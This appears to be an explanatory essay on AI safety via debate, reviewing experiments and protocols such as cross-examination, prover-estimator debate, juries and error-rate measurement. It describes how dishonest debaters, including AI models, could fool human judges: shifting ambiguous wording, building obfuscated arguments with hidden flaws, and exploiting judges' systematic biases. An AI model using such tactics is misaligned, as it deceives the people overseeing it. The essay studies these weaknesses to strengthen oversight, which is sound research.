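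Hackenburg and colleagues think the models won by making more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, because the published figures imply that the coached debaters made only four or five per conversation, yet they matched an AI that made about 12.

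These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, because nobody contradicted the persuader. They also concerned policies with no correct answer, so they measure how well a persuader can change opinions, not how well it can get a judge to choose a falsehood. Still, the tie is useful because debate experiments already limit experts to between 100 and 150 words per turn, and under such limits a skilled person is a much better stand-in for a model than in open conversation. An overseer could make real conditions more like the laboratory's by imposing the same limits on the AI.

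The same limits would restrict an honest expert. The experiment changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered, although speed should matter little to a judge who reads a finished transcript. The models were following general instructions to persuade by providing information, and nobody had trained them against these participants. The tie therefore doesn't show what a model could do in 50 words after thousands of attempts on the same judge.

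Among participants who took part in a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would be of little help to an overseer, who usually gives a verdict straight after reading the arguments.

### Winning by being vague

Some problems with debate do not depend on the experts being faster or better informed. In work published in 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people at OpenAI and found two such problems. According to UK AISI's summary, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by making long arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

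A liar can exploit ambiguous wording. Suppose the question is whether battery A stores more total energy than battery B, and A stores more per kilogram but less in total. The dishonest expert says that A "has more energy." If the honest expert points to the totals, the liar says the comparison was obviously per kilogram. If the honest expert objects that weight is irrelevant, the liar goes back to talking about energy in general. Each reply sounds reasonable, and a judge who doesn't know the subject may never notice that the meaning of "more energy" has changed.

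Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination. The honest expert may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which objection was coming. If the expert asks whether "more energy" means per kilogram or in total, the copy cannot tell which answer will be convenient later. The claim is false if the copy says "in total", and it does not answer the debate's question if the copy says "per kilogram".

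A developer can easily cross-examine a language model as it was earlier in a debate by giving the same model the transcript up to that point. People cannot forget what they have just heard, so an experimenter could instead have two people prepare each case together, then separate them so that one argues and the other answers questions without seeing the debate. But the two may give different answers because they misunderstood each other, and the judge might mistake this for dishonesty. An experiment with people could therefore make cross-examination look worse than it would be with AI.

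### A flaw that neither side can find

The second problem, obfuscated arguments, is more serious. In Irving and colleagues' original example, two experts disagree about how many primes lie below a huge number. The example assumes that the honest expert always knows which half of the range contains the mistake, but sometimes an expert can tell that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong.

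Suppose the question is whether a 200-digit number is prime. It is the product of two different large primes, but neither expert can find them. The dishonest expert says the number is prime. To support this, the expert divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. Exactly one of these million claims is false. The honest expert may know that the number is not prime, because quick tests can show this without finding a divisor. But when the judge asks which claim is false, the honest expert can only guess, with a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

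The judge cannot simply accept the objection that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest expert could say the same about any long, correct argument. Honest experts would then lose whenever the truth took many steps to establish. In this example, the honest expert can instead take the judge through the quick test. The difficulty arises on questions where the honest side has no short argument.

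Neither side knows where the mistake in the liar's argument is, but the liar does not need to know. Greater ability may not help the honest side, because a more capable liar can also construct a longer argument. A weakness first noticed among people is therefore still a concern for far more capable AI systems.

### Letting the opponent estimate instead of accuse

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate as a way around obfuscated arguments. One expert, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to say which is false. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute, says whether it is too high or too low, and supports this by breaking that smaller claim down further. They continue until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

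Take a false argument with 100 steps, all of which must be true. The estimator cannot find the flawed step but can give each one a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is

$$0.99^{100} = 37\%,$$

so the judge has no reason to accept it. To rescue the argument, the prover has to show that particular estimates are too low. The prover does not know where the flaw is, and so cannot tell which steps deserve more confidence. In ordinary debate, the honest side has to find the flaw. Here, the side that made the argument has to defend it step by step.

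The protocol's guarantee depends on stability, which means that small changes in the estimates must not greatly change the conclusion. The 100-step argument is unstable because raising each estimate from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that the argument holds from 37% to 90%, and few judges could say which estimate was better. A claim that rests on what most of five independent witnesses say is more stable. If each witness is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.1% of the time, and if each is right 91% of the time, the majority is right 99.4% of the time.

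An honest prover whose only argument is a long, fragile chain of reasoning might therefore lose despite being right. No one knows how many important questions have stable arguments, and UK AISI accepts that proving stability may be impossible for the protocols people will use in practice.

People would make poor estimators. In the urn experiment by Danz and colleagues, many students reported probabilities closer to 50% than the correct one, even though the correct one was on the screen. An error of less than one percentage point towards 50% would be enough to make a good 100-step argument fail. If prover–estimator debate failed with human estimators, the cause might be a weakness that well-calibrated models would not have.

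### Searching for the judge's blind spots

A judge's mistakes do less harm if they are random than if they are systematic, because a liar cannot plan around random mistakes. Voudouris (2026) argues in the talk abstract *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer the argument towards whatever a judge reliably gets wrong. Researchers call this judge hacking. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies the same weakness in the institute's own plans for debate and in Anthropic's research agenda.

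*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether presentation alone can change verdicts. Two language models debated a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches in a style meant to exploit a common bias, while both sides stayed within the facts of the story. Each of 369 people judged one debate and was paid $4.50, plus 50 cents for identifying the culprit. Rewriting a side's speeches moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average, with an uncertainty range of about three to 14 points.

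The 88 judges who correctly identified which side had used such a style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Warning judges might therefore help, although people who notice manipulation may also be more careful readers in general. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first, compared with 41% when it did not. This difference could come from the speaking order or from the stories themselves, because there were only four stories and the true side always spoke in the same position within each.

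The experiment probably overstates the effect of an average rewrite, because the researchers kept only versions that had swayed at least one language model and had pushed none the other way. This selection is also a mild imitation of what training does. Liu and colleagues told the models which style to use and did not test whether a model would discover such styles by itself. They also gave only one side the advantage. In a debate between two equally skilled experts, both could use the same tricks, and the judge would be misled only if the tricks worked better for falsehoods. That is a concern because Kenton and colleagues think it is much harder to learn to lead a judge to the right solution than to exploit a blind spot.

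Voudouris's partial remedy is a jury. Juries help if the jurors make different mistakes, but if they share a bias, combining their votes can make the outcome worse. To see how much this matters, suppose a liar can choose from 100 arguments, and each juror has a 10% chance of falling for any given one. The liar can predict the jurors' reactions, and the majority decides.

| Jury | Chance that a random argument fools the majority | Chance that at least one of the 100 does |
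|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | over 99.9% |
| Three jurors, independent mistakes | 2.8% | 94% |
| Nine jurors, independent mistakes | 0.09% | 9% |
| Nine jurors, identical mistakes | 10% | over 99.9% |

An experiment that presented three jurors with typical lies would find that they judged correctly 97% of the time, even though a liar who searched for a lie that fooled them could almost always find one. Nine jurors would be much safer, but only if they had different blind spots. The calculation leaves out the liar's opponent, who might expose some of the lies, so the real figures should be better. Still, it shows that a high average does not guarantee safety against an expert who can choose the worst case.

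Carro and colleagues formed human juries of the first kind from individual verdicts. Their debaters defended assigned statements, so, as they acknowledge, the results concern average cases and not the worst arguments an adversary could find. The same is true of the experiments in New York and those by Khan and colleagues.

An experimenter can get closer to the worst case by imitating an AI's search for the most deceptive argument. A model could write 100 versions of the same false argument, and ten people could judge each one. The experimenter would then test the five most deceptive versions on new judges. New judges are needed because the top versions will have owed some of their first-round success to luck. The first round alone takes 1,000 judgments per question, so the method is feasible for only a few questions. But it gives an estimate of how badly the protocol could fail, which a larger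 sample of ordinary debates would not provide.

### Is failure among people stronger evidence than success?

Irving and Askell think a failure with human participants would be easier to believe than a success. This makes sense if the protocol fails because participants lie successfully, since more capable liars should also succeed.

But when debates went wrong in New York, the most common problem was that the honest expert had missed evidence, which a more capable expert might have found. Anyone who had treated the disappointing 2022 results as the stronger evidence would also have given up on debate before the experiments with hidden stories.

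Whether success or failure is more informative depends on how hard the test is. Suppose a protocol has a 50% chance of being sound, meaning that it would work with AI experts who outmatch people. The table shows how one experiment changes that chance under three invented sets of pass rates.

| Experiment | Sound protocols that pass | Unsound protocols that pass | Chance of being sound after a success | After a failure |
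|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled liars | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Unskilled liars and unskilled honest experts | 65% | 60% | 52% | 47% |
| Very skilled liars and hard questions | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

Irving and Askell's claim holds in the first row, where even most unsound protocols pass, so a failure is a bad sign. In the second row, neither result is strong evidence, because sound protocols fail almost as often as unsound ones. In the third row, success is the stronger evidence, because an unsound protocol would rarely pass. An experimenter who wants a positive result to be strong evidence should make the test as hard as possible for the honest side.

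The cause of a failure is also more informative than the failure itself. An honest expert who loses by missing a quotation has made an individual mistake, whereas obfuscated arguments are a problem with the protocol, since even an honest expert who plays as well as possible may be unable to find the flaw. After each failure, the experimenter can give the honest expert more time, or the passage they missed, and repeat the debate with a new judge. If the liar still wins, the failure is much more likely to carry over to more capable AI systems.

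### From short problems to long ones

Experiments with an answer key have another limitation, no matter who plays the expert. Questions that somebody can already answer are usually smaller than the ones developers want oversight for, so a protocol that works in these experiments may not work on larger problems.

A difference in judges' accuracy that is too small to detect in the laboratory can matter much more on longer arguments. Suppose judges assess each step of an argument correctly either 99.9% or 99.99% of the time, and one mistake makes the verdict wrong. On arguments with ten steps, they would reach the right verdict 99% of the time in the first case and 99.9% in the second. An experiment with 260 judgments would then produce two or three errors in the first case and probably none in the second, which is too small a difference to be sure of. On arguments with 1,000 steps, they would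 be right 37% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second.

One response is to measure a trend and extend it. The evidence that debate among people works better with more skilled experts is still thin, but models cover a wider range of ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the judge in a debate between models did better as its own general ability rose, while the debaters' results stayed the same because one could win only when the other lost. This suggests that a good enough judge could withstand very persuasive debaters, provided they compete rather than cooperate to deceive it. But a human judge does not improve with each new generation of models. Elasky and colleagues note that in the same study, debate was the most successful of four oversight games at a given gap in ability, yet all four became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

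Mathematical proof avoids extrapolation because a theorem about debate can cover problems of any size. But the proof relies on assumptions, such as stability, that nobody knows how to check for an ordinary question about medicine or research.

Advocates of a third approach, synthetic scalable oversight, criticise both of these and propose replacing real questions with large artificial networks of claims. The computer stores which claims are true and how much each one supports the others. Very small models then learn to argue by revealing parts of the network to a simulated judge. Because these models do not need to understand language, researchers can train them in minutes and make the problems as large as they like. Researchers could then see directly if a protocol works on small networks but breaks down on large ones.

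The approach's main weakness is the choice of network. Debate might work well if arguments form tight clusters and badly if they do not, and nobody has mapped all the arguments on a real question, including the useless ones that no one writes down. The simulated judge also weighs evidence by the laws of probability, which the judges in New York clearly did not. Experiments with people could provide the missing data, such as how much a judge's belief changes after a genuine quotation, an unsupported claim or a rebuttal.

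### Human error as a number to measure

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* specifies more exactly what laboratory experiments need to measure. It calculates how many mistakes a procedure can tolerate from its human reviewer, whereas many formal analyses of debate define the correct answer as whatever the human says. The reviewer checks one detail of a claim at a time, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. The calculation requires two numbers: how often a false claim passes a check, and how often the reviewer carries out a check incorrectly.

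In one of the paper's examples, a conference organiser checks a schedule for conflicts. Suppose the schedule has 1,000 requirements, and the organiser wants at most a 5% chance of accepting one that breaks a tenth of them. Checking one requirement at random misses the problem up to 90% of the time, and more often if the organiser makes mistakes. The organiser can also reject a perfect schedule, because each check is another chance to see a conflict that isn't there.

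| Mistakes per check | Checks needed | Perfect schedules accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29 | 97% |
| 1% | 32 | 72% |
| 5% | 59 | 5% |

An organiser who gets 95% of checks right would still reject nearly every good schedule. If the checks were more powerful, so that each one exposed a bad schedule at least half of the time, five would be enough, and an organiser who got 1% of them wrong would accept 95% of perfect schedules.

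An experiment could measure these error rates by paying people for each correct check. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the experimenter needs about 300 checks without a mistake, and for 0.1%, about 3,000. The rate will also vary with the reviewer's expertise and tiredness and with the difficulty of the check, so one figure will not suit every task. The paper reports only simulations in which language models play both parts.

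Breaking a task into small checks does not guarantee that people will do them well. The paper cites an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2020), in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments but disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

The guarantee must also hold whatever the AI does, but an experiment can measure how often mistakes happen only under the strategies it includes. A model that learned to phrase its answers confusingly could raise the error rate above the measured one. This is least likely when the check leaves no room for persuasion, as when the organiser compares two entries in a fixed timetable. Results with ordinary participants should carry over well for such checks, because the expert's cleverness hardly matters.

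Even accurate measurements of people would answer only part of the question. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* combines debate with three other requirements: good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training explores enough of what the model could do. Experiments with people can measure the quality of human input and look for cases where a solution to obfuscated arguments fails. They provide no evidence about exploration, which depends on how the model learns.

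### Protocols still to try on people

UK AISI lists several experiments it would like researchers to run with human participants. Some concern ways of combining judges, such as giving more weight to confident ones or letting them talk first, and Carro and colleagues have since tried both. The institute also wants researchers to study debate itself by replicating the benefit of cross-examination, testing prover–estimator debate, and finding out how small changes affect a protocol's results.

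None of the experiments by Michael, Khan, Rahman, Carro, Liu and their colleagues included cross-examination or prover–estimator debate. Liu and colleagues came closest to meeting the third request, because they changed how one side argued but kept the facts the same. However, they chose rewrites for how well they could sway a judge, and a test of stability would also need changes that should not matter.

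An experimenter can test prover–estimator debate without unusually capable experts by setting a time limit that prevents anyone from checking a whole argument. Suppose a calculation has 500 steps and the computer has altered one at random. Both experts know that the answer is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault. In ordinary debate, an honest expert with time to check 50 steps has a one in ten chance of finding the error. The experimenter can then test whether honest experts win more often when they only have to give probabilities. Half of the calculations should contain no error, with the dishonest expert attacking them, because otherwise a judge could do well by rejecting every long argument. The experts could use a calculator to combine their probabilities, so that poor arithmetic does not decide the result.

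A test of small changes is easier to run. The experimenter takes a finished debate, swaps the order of two arguments or rewords a sentence without changing its meaning, and gives the two versions to different judges. If each judge is right 84% of the time, independently of the others, two judges will disagree in 27% of cases even when they read the same transcript. The experimenter therefore needs some pairs of judges to read identical versions, and should count only disagreement above the rate in those pairs as a sign of instability.
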